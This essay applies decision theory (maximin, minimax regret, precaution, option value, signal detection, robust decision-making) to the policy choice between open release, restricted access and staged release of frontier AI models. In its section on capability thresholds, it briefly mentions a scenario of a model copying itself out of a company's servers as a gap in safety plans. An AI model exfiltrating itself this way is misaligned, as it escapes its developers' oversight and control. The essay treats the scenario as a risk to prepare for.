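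Writers disagree about which choice is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would certainly do some harm to animals that drink there. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin recommends leaving the lake alone. But the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret recommends treating the lake. Hansson thinks that precaution means avoiding the worst case, while other writers have based it on regret. Steel objects that one principle cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other. Maximin and minimax regret also give conflicting recommendations about access to AI.

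### The charge that precaution forbids everything

Suppose that any score below 20 on the shared table counts as a catastrophe, that all three states are plausible enough to take seriously, and that the remedy is to reject any option that could lead to one. This rules out open release, which scores 10 in the misuse state, and restricted access, which scores 5 in the concentration state. Staged release passes because it never scores below 35.

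Without staged release, precaution would rule out every option. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, also argues that strong precaution in general forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Long tests of new drugs protect patients from dangerous ones, but some people will die waiting for drugs that work. The cost of a rule can also lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein describes an American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. On one disputed estimate of the link between income and health, spending that much could lead to about 30 deaths.

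The two options that lobbyists added in the regret example also fail. Forced dispersal scores 0 in the misuse state. A worldwide halt to frontier AI scores 10 in the calm state because it gives up so much useful technology, even though it sounds like the most cautious policy. The halt would pass if a missed benefit didn't count as a catastrophe, since its lowest remaining score is 40. Sunstein would reject this exception, at least when the missed benefit is a medicine.

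Sunstein argues that many people think strong precaution tells them what to do, even though it forbids everything, because they look at only some of the dangers. People notice vivid risks more than dull ones, and losses more than benefits they never received. On the shared table, someone who looks only at the misuse column will find that precaution rules out only open release, while someone who looks only at the concentration column will find that it rules out only restricted access.

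The result also depends on the cut-off for catastrophe. Any cut-off above 10 and up to 35 gives the same result as 20. At 8, only restricted access fails, and at 40, all three options fail. Maximin would still rank the options in every case, but this kind of precautionary principle only sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable.

### Steel's reply

Steel takes the charge seriously and rejects several common answers to it. One is to ignore dangers supported by too little evidence. This helps only if the remedy's dangers fall below the standard of evidence, and the dangers of AI misuse and AI power concentration may both meet it.

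Another answer is that precaution only makes sense in a context. On this view, a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is guarding against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to ignore resistant bacteria when deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics. There is equally little reason to ignore abuse of power when deciding who controls AI.

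Some philosophers appeal instead to the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that regulating is also an act, so this idea can't justify regulation. For AI, the idea gives developers a reason not to publish model weights, since publishing them is an act and withholding them is not. But it also gives governments a reason not to forbid publication, since forbidding it is an act too, and if the licensing system leads to tyranny, the government has done harm.

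Steel answers that the precaution must be proportionate. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, this involves consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that it would also recommend against. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions.

Restricted access fails the consistency test here because it is meant to prevent a catastrophe but could, by the same standard, lead to one. Staged release passes, and efficiency could then help settle its details. If delays of six months and three years would both keep every score above 20, the shorter delay is better because people lose fewer benefits in the calm state.

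Steel's reply works on the shared table only because the table contains an option that avoids both disasters. If delay helped defence so little that staged release scored 15 in the misuse state, every option would fail. A follower of Steel would then have to change the harm condition or the knowledge condition until some remedy passed, and could do so in more than one way. With a catastrophe cut-off of 8, the principle consistently recommends open release over restricted access. If the cut-off stays at 20 but the principle counts only dangers that researchers have studied in controlled experiments, someone could include misuse, leave out concentration, and consistently recommend restricted access. Steel's test catches people who apply a standard only to the other side's policy, but it doesn't settle which standard to use.

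### Two things that may be impossible to undo

Many people think precaution matters most when a mistake is permanent. Supporters of restriction argue that a government can always open a closed model later but can never reverse its release. AI Frontiers favours openness but accepts that a published model may be impossible to withdraw if someone later discovers a dangerous ability in it.

Supporters of openness argue that power is just as hard to take back. People who control the strongest AI could use it to watch their opponents, win elections or defeat rivals, and the people who might have removed them would lose the means to do it. A milder worry is that one company could dominate the market, though that is far from a permanent tyranny. Kaivanto quotes a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that action on competition in AI may be ineffective if it comes too late in a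 winner-takes-all market.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how much irreversibility should count. Their example was a piece of wild land that a government could develop now or later. If it waits, it may learn how valuable the wilderness is and can still build. If it builds now, what it learns later is no use. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it, which in the notation of the earlier sections is

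E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where E is the expected value over the states. The first term is the average score of someone who learns the state and then chooses. The second is the best average score of someone who has to choose first. The difference is never negative.

This reasoning can be applied to AI with two periods of equal importance and a probability of 0.2 each for misuse and concentration. The example leaves out staged release because that option's scores already include opening the models later. A government that opens the models now scores an average of 72 in each period, or 144 in total. One that restricts them now averages 63 in the first period. If it then learns which state it is in, it can keep them closed in the misuse state and open them in the other two, for an average of 84 in the second period. Its total is then 147, so restricting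 first is better, even though open release has the higher average in any single period. The option value is 84 − 72 = 12 points.

Now suppose abusive controllers would refuse to give up the models. In the concentration state, the government then gets a score of 5 in the second period as well. The second-period average falls from 84 to 75 and the total falls to 138, so opening the models now is better.

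More generally, with *m* and *c* as the probabilities of misuse and concentration, restricting first is better when

- *m* is above 0.25 + 0.31*c*, the same tie line as before, if the government learns nothing
- *m* is above 0.14 + 0.18*c*, if it learns the state and can reverse course
- *m* is above 0.14 + 0.5*c*, if it learns the state but cannot take power back from abusive controllers

With *c* at 0.2, these thresholds are about 0.31, 0.18 and 0.24. The case for waiting is stronger because nobody can recall released weights, but the possibility of entrenched power removes about half of that gain.

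Two equal periods may give the long run too little weight. If the second period matters more than three times as much as the first, restricting first is again the better choice in the example, even with entrenched controllers. The loss from a short wait becomes trivial, so the long-run choice depends on comparing a permanent loss of 60 points with probability *m* against one of 45 points with probability *c*.

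Arrow and Fisher thought that irreversible actions can be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, which people should then weigh against the costs as usual. With *m* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.2, opening the models at once is better in all three cases above.

Waiting also has no option value unless people learn something while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish what people can learn through research from what they can learn only by going ahead. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is oil. If going ahead is the only way to learn, the case for doing some of it is stronger.

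Developers can test a closed model's ability to help attackers, but it is harder to learn in a laboratory whether defenders would keep up with real attackers. Publishing weaker models first would reveal something about how attackers and defenders use open weights, although a stronger model might help attackers in ways that a weaker one cannot. Researchers cannot study abuse of power in a trial, so going ahead may be the only way to learn about it, and by then it may be too late to use the information.

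### Small risks of ruin

Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of weighing where ruin is possible. A gambler who loses everything cannot play again, however good the later bets would have been. If each bet carries a small, fixed chance of ruin *p*, the chance of being ruined at some point in *n* bets is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each bet carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 bets and approaches certainty as the bets continue. Each bet may look reasonable alone, but the same reasoning would justify the next one. Taleb and colleagues add that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can make up for even a tiny chance of it.

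The way small risks accumulate is a good objection to judging each model release separately. If every new open model had a 1% chance of leading to human extinction, 50 of them would have about a 40% chance. But permanent tyranny is also a kind of ruin. If the people in charge of restricted AI had a 1% chance each year of making themselves impossible to remove, the chance over 50 years would also be about 40%.

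The argument about infinite harm is less useful. If open release and restricted access both carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm, and nobody can say which is worse. The same is true of staged release unless its chance of ruin is exactly zero, so Sunstein's complaint about paralysis applies to all three options.

The argument about repetition is sounder, but it holds only if the risk stays about the same size each time. If the first release had a 1% chance of ruin and better defences halved the risk with each later release, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 2%, however many releases followed. A government should therefore ask whether the risks from new models and from the people who control them are falling fast enough.

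Taleb and colleagues also suggest looking at how harm spreads. Failures that stay local are tolerable, but a failure in a tightly connected system can make the whole system collapse at once. They are more suspicious of systems designed from the top than of ones that grew by local trial and error. An advocate of openness could use this reasoning against control by a few companies, since one failure or coup would affect everyone. An advocate of restriction could answer that an engineered virus is one of the clearest examples of harm that spreads.

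### Who should have to prove what

An AI Frontiers essay argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable, no less burdensome measure would address it, and the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. A 10% risk estimated from thousands of cases should influence policy more than a 10% risk that somebody guessed. Without such a standard, the essay warns, people will depend on a few companies for a basic technology, which it calls "digital feudalism".

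The essay does accept controls on tools that have no plausible lawful use, and it would let governments require independent tests before a release if necessary. But it applies its standard of proof to restrictions on openness and not to its own prediction of digital feudalism. That prediction has some support, since a handful of companies already dominate search and cloud computing, but it too is a forecast about what AI will do to society.

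One way to judge the evidence is the marginal-risk test, which measures how much danger a model adds to what already exists. If an attacker would succeed 2% of the time using search engines and older models, and 3% of the time with the new model as well, the new model adds one percentage point of risk. Hong and colleagues' biology trial was a test of this kind, since both groups had the internet. According to AI Frontiers, there was little evidence in August 2025 that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk over the baseline.

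Judging a model's release by how much danger it adds to what existing tools already pose is sensible, since a ban that leaves attackers with equally good tools achieves little. But if ten developers each publish a model that adds one point of danger, and each counts the earlier models as part of the baseline, every release looks minor while the total danger rises by ten points. The test should also apply to restriction. A few companies and governments already have a great deal of power, so the test should measure how much more they would gain from keeping the strongest models to themselves.

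Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that demanding strong evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and a disaster without precedent produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that record made engineers take warnings less seriously.

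Casper and colleagues also print three pleas to wait for better evidence and invite readers to guess the source of each. The pleas were about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and AI in 2024. They point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not list. This is a good reason to check such arguments carefully, but people also said there was too little evidence about many things that turned out to be harmless.

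Casper and colleagues' main proposal treats two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as publishing them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence and usually cost little.

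Casper and colleagues therefore disagree with AI Frontiers less than the titles suggest, since both would accept outside testing. For the same reason, they have not made a case for restricted access, which is a substantive rule. Reports and inspections could reveal abuse by licensed developers as well as dangerous abilities in their models, so the same process rules would help with both dangers.

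Bronwyn Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that no regulator can prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Governments should therefore rely more on arranging ways to put harm right after it occurs, including insurance. This could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but compensation is not much use after a catastrophe that kills most of the people who would claim it, or under a government that controls the courts.

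### Precaution about government

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" rules about what companies can sell. They describe three features that make a government's action extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has occurred.
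- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that someone else misuses.
- It avoids the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these features an action has, the stronger its justification should be. A licensing law that Congress passed after a full debate would have the first two, while the same system under an emergency order would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan are not very worried about voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

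Their own argument has a precautionary form, though they do not call it that. The harm they fear is a "permanent expansion of government powers" over what people may build, publish and research. Nobody can prove that this will happen, but they want governments to avoid the first steps towards it. They argue that other powerful technologies will follow AI, and that each will bring demands for similar controls. They also think attempts to stop the spread of AI would be brittle, so governments would keep needing stronger ones.

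The historical examples are mixed. The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, which shows that officials can overreach but that others can reverse it. Dynamite bombings, however, helped bring about lasting FBI surveillance. Neither case involved a government with AI that could help it stay in power.

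Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also think public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If so, restriction gives people only a few months to learn, and the option value of waiting is smaller than in the two-period example. Such a short lag would also make lasting domination by today's leading developers less likely, as long as governments do not also suppress the models that are catching up.

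### False alarms and misses

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory to work out how much evidence a regulator should require. Engineers and psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The regulator scores the evidence about a technology. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off will lead the regulator to restrict some harmless technologies (false alarms) or permit some harmful ones (misses).

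The cut-off with the lowest expected cost is the score at which the evidence is *K* times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a harmless one, where

*K* = (probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a miss)

The regulator should restrict the technology if the evidence is stronger than the threshold *K*. Weak evidence is enough when misses are much worse than false alarms, because *K* is then low, but the regulator should wait for stronger evidence when false alarms are worse.

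In the choice between open release and restricted access, a miss is opening the models in the misuse state, which loses 60 points. A false alarm is restricting them in one of the other states, which loses 45 points in the concentration state and 20 in the calm one. With probabilities of 0.2 each for misuse and concentration, the expected losses are 0.2 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 = 21 for false alarms and 0.2 × 60 = 12 for misses. *K* is therefore 21 ÷ 12 = 1.75, and the regulator should restrict the models only if the evidence is at least 1.75 times as likely in the misuse state as outside it. If concentration were impossible and calm had a probability of 0.8, *K* would be only 1.33.

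This answers part of Sunstein's complaint, because the danger that a precaution creates raises the standard of evidence for adopting it. Kaivanto argues that, for this reason, weak precaution is compatible with a weak "innovation principle", under which regulators consider what is lost by blocking new technology. The two principles cover opposite sides of the same calculation. No calculation can reconcile the stronger versions, because each treats one kind of mistake as infinitely bad.

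The model also shows what happens when the evidence is poor. Let *d* be the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless technologies, measured in standard deviations, and let harmless ones have an average score of 0. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the best cut-off is

ln(*K*) ÷ *d* + *d* ÷ 2

With *K* at 1.75 and *d* at 1, the cut-off is about 1.06, and the test results affect the decision. If *d* is only 0.1, the cut-off rises to about 5.6, a score that almost nothing would reach, so the regulator should permit the technology whatever the test shows. Someone who gives misuse a probability of 0.4 and concentration 0.1 has a *K* of about 0.6. With *d* still at 0.1, the cut-off is then about −5, and the regulator should restrict everything.

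Kaivanto thinks this can explain polarisation. When people don't trust the evidence, small differences in how they see the possible losses push them to opposite extremes, even if both sides are rational. Between the extremes, Kaivanto recommends that regulators wait and monitor. Besides informing officials, the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose might therefore help people with different values of *K* reach the same decision more often, if the rules led to tests that both sides trusted.

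But *K* depends on probabilities, which the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary, and on losses that interest groups will dispute. Kaivanto also doubts that the method suits general-purpose AI models, because they have so many possible uses that nobody can list the losses from each of the two mistakes. For narrower products, some regulators run "sandboxes", trials of limited length and size that limit the damage from any mistake while the regulators learn. A developer could try something similar by giving a few hundred outside users monitored access to a new model, but this would not work if it published the model's weights.

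## Robust decision-making: testing options across many futures

In robust decision-making, analysts take a proposed policy, run it through many possible futures, and look for the ones in which it fails. By contrast, analysts need probabilities and losses before they can use signal detection theory to recommend anything. RAND, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision-making around the turn of the century for problems where the parties can't agree on a forecast.

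Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the usual approach "predict-then-act" because analysts make a best estimate of the future, then find the best policy for it. This works well if the prediction is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people argue about the prediction rather than the policy, or choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. RAND's analysts instead ask what someone would have to believe to reject one option and choose another. The tie line between open release and restricted access is a small example of an answer to that question.

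### The steps

The participants begin by listing four things. For access to AI, the lists might include:

- Uncertainties: how much the strongest models help attackers, how quickly defenders catch up, and whether anyone could remove controllers who abused their power
- Options: open release, restricted access, and staged release with delays of different lengths
- Causal relations: for example, how a longer delay affects both the state of defences and the power of whoever holds the models in the meantime
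- Measures of success: lives saved, political freedom, and the benefits of cheaper and better technology

Analysts then build a computer model of the causal relations and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one complete set of values for the model's uncertain inputs. In one future, for example, defenders fix software flaws within a week and courts would stop a company that abused its position. A statistical program searches the results for the combinations of inputs that separate a policy's failures from its successes. The participants use these combinations to revise the policy, and the analysts test it again. The final plan often includes warning signs to monitor and the actions to take if they appear.

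Lempert and colleagues describe how this helped a water agency in Southern California. The agency had written a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, and the agency counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than expected, including the cost of shortages. The plan failed in about 120. The main cause was a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain, at least a 3% drop in the share of rain that reached the groundwater, and larger than expected effects of climate change on imported water. If any of the three was missing, the plan generally did reasonably well.

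The agency could then compare remedies. If it took the same first steps but checked supply against demand every five years, and acted when the gap grew too large, the number of failures dropped to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of water from wet years reduced it to 25. Most of the improvement came from the commitment to check and respond. This is encouraging for policies that can be reversed, but less so for publishing model weights, which can't be undone.

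Another of their examples is the US Congress's 2007 decision on whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they relied on an untested assumption that without it Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs, including this one, over thousands of model runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any share except zero, and Congress renewed it.

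The debate over access to AI rests on similar assumptions. Supporters of temporary restrictions usually assume that somebody will lift them, and supporters of openness often assume that defenders will use the models as quickly as attackers do. The method would vary each assumption to find how wrong it could be before the policy that depends on it failed.

### Polluting a lake

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared robust strategies with expected utility and the precautionary principle on one problem. A village on a clear lake wants economic development, which adds phosphorus to the water. If the phosphorus exceeds a critical concentration, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, perhaps permanently, and nobody knows exactly what that concentration is.

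ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise, sets out the model. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and gains about 0.1 from nature, plus whatever the village adds, *L*. If the lake is above the threshold, another 0.25 comes back into the water each year. With steady pollution the concentration therefore settles at about

(0.1 + *L*) ÷ 0.8 in a clear lake, or (0.35 + *L*) ÷ 0.8 in a cloudy one

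Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the lake has turned cloudy. Even if the village stops polluting, the concentration settles at about 0.44, so the lake stays cloudy. With a threshold of 0.9, the same lake would clear. The village therefore can't know in advance whether it could undo its mistake.

In the exercise, the village's best evidence, from neighbouring lakes, suggests a threshold of around 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The village gains one point for each unit of pollution and loses ten for each year the lake is cloudy. If it fully trusts the evidence, the strategy with the highest expected utility starts with pollution of 0.31 and raises it gradually. A more cautious strategy starts at 0.01, raises pollution more slowly and leaves a larger safety margin.

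| True threshold | Trusting strategy | Cautious strategy | Regret of the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 | 293 |

If 0.3 and 0.9 were the only possible thresholds, the village would need to consider 0.9 about 37 times as likely as 0.3 to prefer the trusting strategy. Lempert and Collins treated a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the exercise, the trusting strategy's regret exceeded 12 only when the threshold was below 0.6, and the cautious strategy's regret never exceeded it.

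These figures show how the comparison works but are not the paper's own results. The exercise's author could not fully reproduce the paper, estimated the cautious strategy's settings from a graph, and measured regret against only these two strategies.

Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of robustness: giving up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably well over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust methods keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. They also concluded that a robust strategy may be better than the one with the highest expected utility if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

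The idea of giving up some performance has a simple formula. Let *z* be the chooser's confidence in their own probabilities, from 0 to 1. Each option's score is then

*z* × (expected regret if those probabilities are right) + (1 − *z*) × (expected regret under the worst probabilities)

and the lowest score wins. Take the person who gives misuse and concentration a probability of 0.1 each. If those are right, expected regret is 6 for open release and 16 for staged release. If any probabilities at all are possible, the worst cases are 60 and 25. Open release is therefore the better choice only if *z* is above about 0.78. The person who thinks misuse has a probability of 0.5 needs a *z* above about 0.73 to prefer restricted access to staged release. Each of them can keep their favourite policy, but only by being fairly sure of numbers that the other rejects.

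The lake is an easier problem than AI in one important way. A village that pollutes less gives up some income but does not bring a different disaster closer, whereas a government that keeps AI models closed to limit misuse may make power concentration more likely. In the lake model, observations of the threshold are very noisy until pollution gets close to it, so the village learns most about the danger when it is nearly too late, and the same may be true of AI.

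### Setting a pass mark

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough. A robust version sets a pass mark and prefers the option that reaches it in the most futures. Even the three futures in the shared table show how much the choice depends on the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Open release | Restricted access | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
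| 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 30, staged release passes in all three states, while open release fails in the misuse state and restricted access fails in the concentration state. At 50, staged release passes only in the calm state and drops to last place. Restricted access ranks first at 60, and open release ranks first at 90. People who agree on every score can therefore arrive at any of the three policies, depending on the pass mark they choose.

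A mark of 30 suits someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster. A mark of 50 suits someone who thinks a world that scores 35 or 45 is unacceptable and would rather have a good result in two states than a mediocre one in all three. That view isn't unreasonable, but it is a value judgement that a computer model can't make. RAND's researchers give no general rule for setting the mark. Analysts often adjust it after seeing how the policies perform, which can help people work out what they want but also lets analysts choose a mark that favours their own preferred policy.

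The test also doesn't measure how badly an option fails. With a pass mark of 30, forced dispersal passes in as many states as open release, even though it scores 0 in the misuse state.

The choice of futures matters just as much. Staged release scores 45 in the misuse state, which is 58% of the way from open release's 10 to restricted access's 70. In the concentration state it scores 35, which is 67% of the way from restricted access's 5 to open release's 50. An analyst who is unsure of both percentages could try every value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, giving 11 futures for each danger. Staged release passes if it scores at least 30, which requires at least 33% in the misuse state and 56% in the concentration state. It therefore passes in 7 misuse futures and 5 concentration futures, or 12 of 22. Open release and restricted access each pass in 11, because each scores above 30 in every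 future for one danger and below 30 in every future for the other.

The participants can now revise staged release where the analysis shows it is weakest. If independent inspectors raised its worst score under abusive controllers from 5 to 20, staged release would need only 33% there and would pass in 14 of the 22 futures. But if the analyst had thought that neither percentage could exceed 50, the original version would have passed in only 2 of 12 futures, compared with 6 for each of the other options.

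### Robust satisficing as a vote

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether robust satisficing makes sense as a rule for choosing, not only as a way of exploring a problem. They begin with apparent problems with the alternatives. The policy with the highest expected value under someone's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids this but judges each policy only by the most pessimistic probabilities, even if another policy would do better under more moderate ones.

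They suggest thinking of each probability in the range as a voter. In plurality voting, each voter names one favourite, so the winner is the policy that ranks first in expected value over the largest part of the range. In approval voting, each voter can approve of several policies. This corresponds to robust satisficing, where the winner is the policy whose expected value is good enough over the largest part of the range.

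A well-known fault of plurality voting is that similar candidates split the vote. Suppose the probability of misuse is between 0.1 and 0.4, the probability of concentration is between 0.1 and 0.2, and every point in the range counts equally. Open release has the highest expected value on about 65% of the range, restricted access on 33% and staged release on 2%. If two near-copies replace open release, one with the training code and one without, and each is slightly better than the other on half of that 65%, then each gets about 32% and restricted access wins. Under approval voting the copies would not compete, because a voter can approve of both. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters a lot in policy, where anyone can divide an option into as many versions as they like.

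Approval voting has this advantage only if the pass mark is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as low regret, so adding an option can turn a pass into a failure. With a regret limit of 25, staged release passes in every state of the shared table. Adding forced dispersal raises staged release's regret in the concentration state from 15 to 60, so it fails there. Lempert has defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid looking foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, and add that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it.

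A fixed mark does not remove the need to choose its level, as the same range of probabilities shows:

| Pass mark for expected value | Open release | Restricted access | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| 65 | 69% | 67% | 71% |
| 70 | 50% | 5% | 29% |

Each policy comes first at one of these marks, though the marks are only ten points apart.

Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that the method brings back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. To say that a policy passes on "most" of the range, someone has to decide how much each part counts. If all points count equally because they are equally likely to be right, the chooser in effect believes that misuse has a probability of 0.25 and concentration 0.15, and might as well use expected value.

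Their partial answer is that if the evidence doesn't support any single probability, no point in the range is the right one, and the size of a region is not the chance that the truth lies in it. But this answer doesn't apply when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. Splitting the concentration column into "companies abuse their control" and "governments abuse their control", with the same scores in both, gives open release 3 passes out of 4 at a mark of 30 or 50, and restricted access 2. Splitting misuse into biological and cyber attacks reverses those counts, though neither split adds any information about the world.

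They tentatively conclude that approval voting may be better than plurality voting, but that other systems that need no pass mark could be better still. They also doubt that experience can settle the question soon, because the method is recent and the policies it is meant for will take decades or longer to play out.

It may be safest to use the vote to narrow the options and then decide on other grounds. Mogensen and Thorstad allow this, suggesting that passing in many futures could be necessary but not sufficient for a good choice.

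### Policies that survive a wrong assumption

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this approach in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want policymakers to "prioritize robustness", meaning to choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They consider two main futures, one with normal AI and one with a superintelligence, and do not propose running models through thousands.

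"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage from later shocks. It sorts resilience measures into four groups, three of which contain "no regret" policies that should help whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes superintelligent. The first group protects democratic foundations such as a free press. The second builds technical expertise in government and funds research on risks. The third consists of direct defences, such as incentives for software developers to use AI against attackers. The fourth group, which includes open releases of AI models, helps if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

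By their own account, then, open release is not robust. They reject limits on who can have powerful AI partly because such limits would do harm if AI is normal, but open release could do harm if it isn't. Neither policy passes the test, so their preference for openness must rest on their other reasons, which include the difficulty of enforcing restrictions and the burden of proof on governments that limit freedom. They also regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, which is a judgement about likelihood even though they give no number.

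The no-regret measures may matter more to the choice than the essay suggests. If better defences raised open release's score in the misuse state from 10 to 30, open release would meet a pass mark of 30 in every state. To do the same, restricted access would need checks on its controllers that raised its score in the concentration state from 5 to 30. People who disagree about access could work on both the defences and the checks, and whichever succeeded first would make one side's policy easier to defend.

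The American government reached a similar position in 2024. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of a longer report, the telecommunications agency NTIA found that models were changing too quickly for anyone to say whether open weights add more risk than benefit. The agency pointed to methods for deep uncertainty, such as mapping out scenarios and setting dates to reconsider a plan. Its report advised the government to monitor open models for now instead of restricting them.

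The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, but by July 2026 the administration was considering action against them, Axios reported. Monitoring is most useful if a government announces in advance which findings would lead to which actions. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a policy change responds to evidence or to lobbying.

### Capability thresholds as warning signs

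Advocates of safety restrictions also have a plan with warning signs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised to tighten controls when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes these policies as firm commitments to withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing, with named decision-makers and required reports. The companies only have to agree on what to do if a test shows a certain ability, not on how likely an attack is.

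Mengesha argues that such policies control a single company's decisions well but prepare society poorly for failure. They treat each hazard separately, so they have no trigger for some events. One is a cyber attack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories. Another is a model that copies itself out of a company's servers but fails to make itself more capable, leaving it unclear how dangerous the model is. Anthropic has also said it could lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without them, which makes the plan more adaptable but less protective.

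Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can weaken cooperation. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to each. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha presents RAND's method as the model for this kind of thinking but does not use it to compare policies on access.

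Capability thresholds cover only one of the two dangers in the shared table, because they measure what a model can do and not what its controllers are doing with it. When a model crosses a threshold, the usual response is also to keep it in fewer hands, which makes abuse easier. A more balanced plan would include warning signs about the controllers, such as a developer refusing an inspection, an official using a restricted model against political opponents, or a government extending an emergency licence past its end date. It would also need a response that the controllers could not block. An independent body could, for example, hold copies of the weights and give them to several rival organisations if a court found serious abuse, although that body would then have a good deal of power too.

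### What a full analysis would need

RAND's researchers have begun to write about AI in these terms, but mostly without simulations. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes the general case for using the approach in a period of rapid change. He argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust in experts, and that having experts and the public test solutions together could help repair it.

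*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies scenarios to AI, describing four futures between abundance and catastrophe. All four have large benefits, but the type and scale of the damage vary. Jackson expects damaging accidents to become a normal part of life with AI, because people are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complicated and tightly connected. Jackson concludes that the ability to withstand and recover from accidents is a good hedge, since a country that develops advanced AI later but manages its risks better could end up ahead.

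This supports investment in resilience across a range of futures, but it can't show whether open release or restricted access is better. To keep the scenarios simple, Jackson ignores how benefits and costs are distributed within a country. Power concentration is largely about distribution, so a future in which a small group takes most of the benefits and uses them to dominate everyone else could look like one of the better ones.

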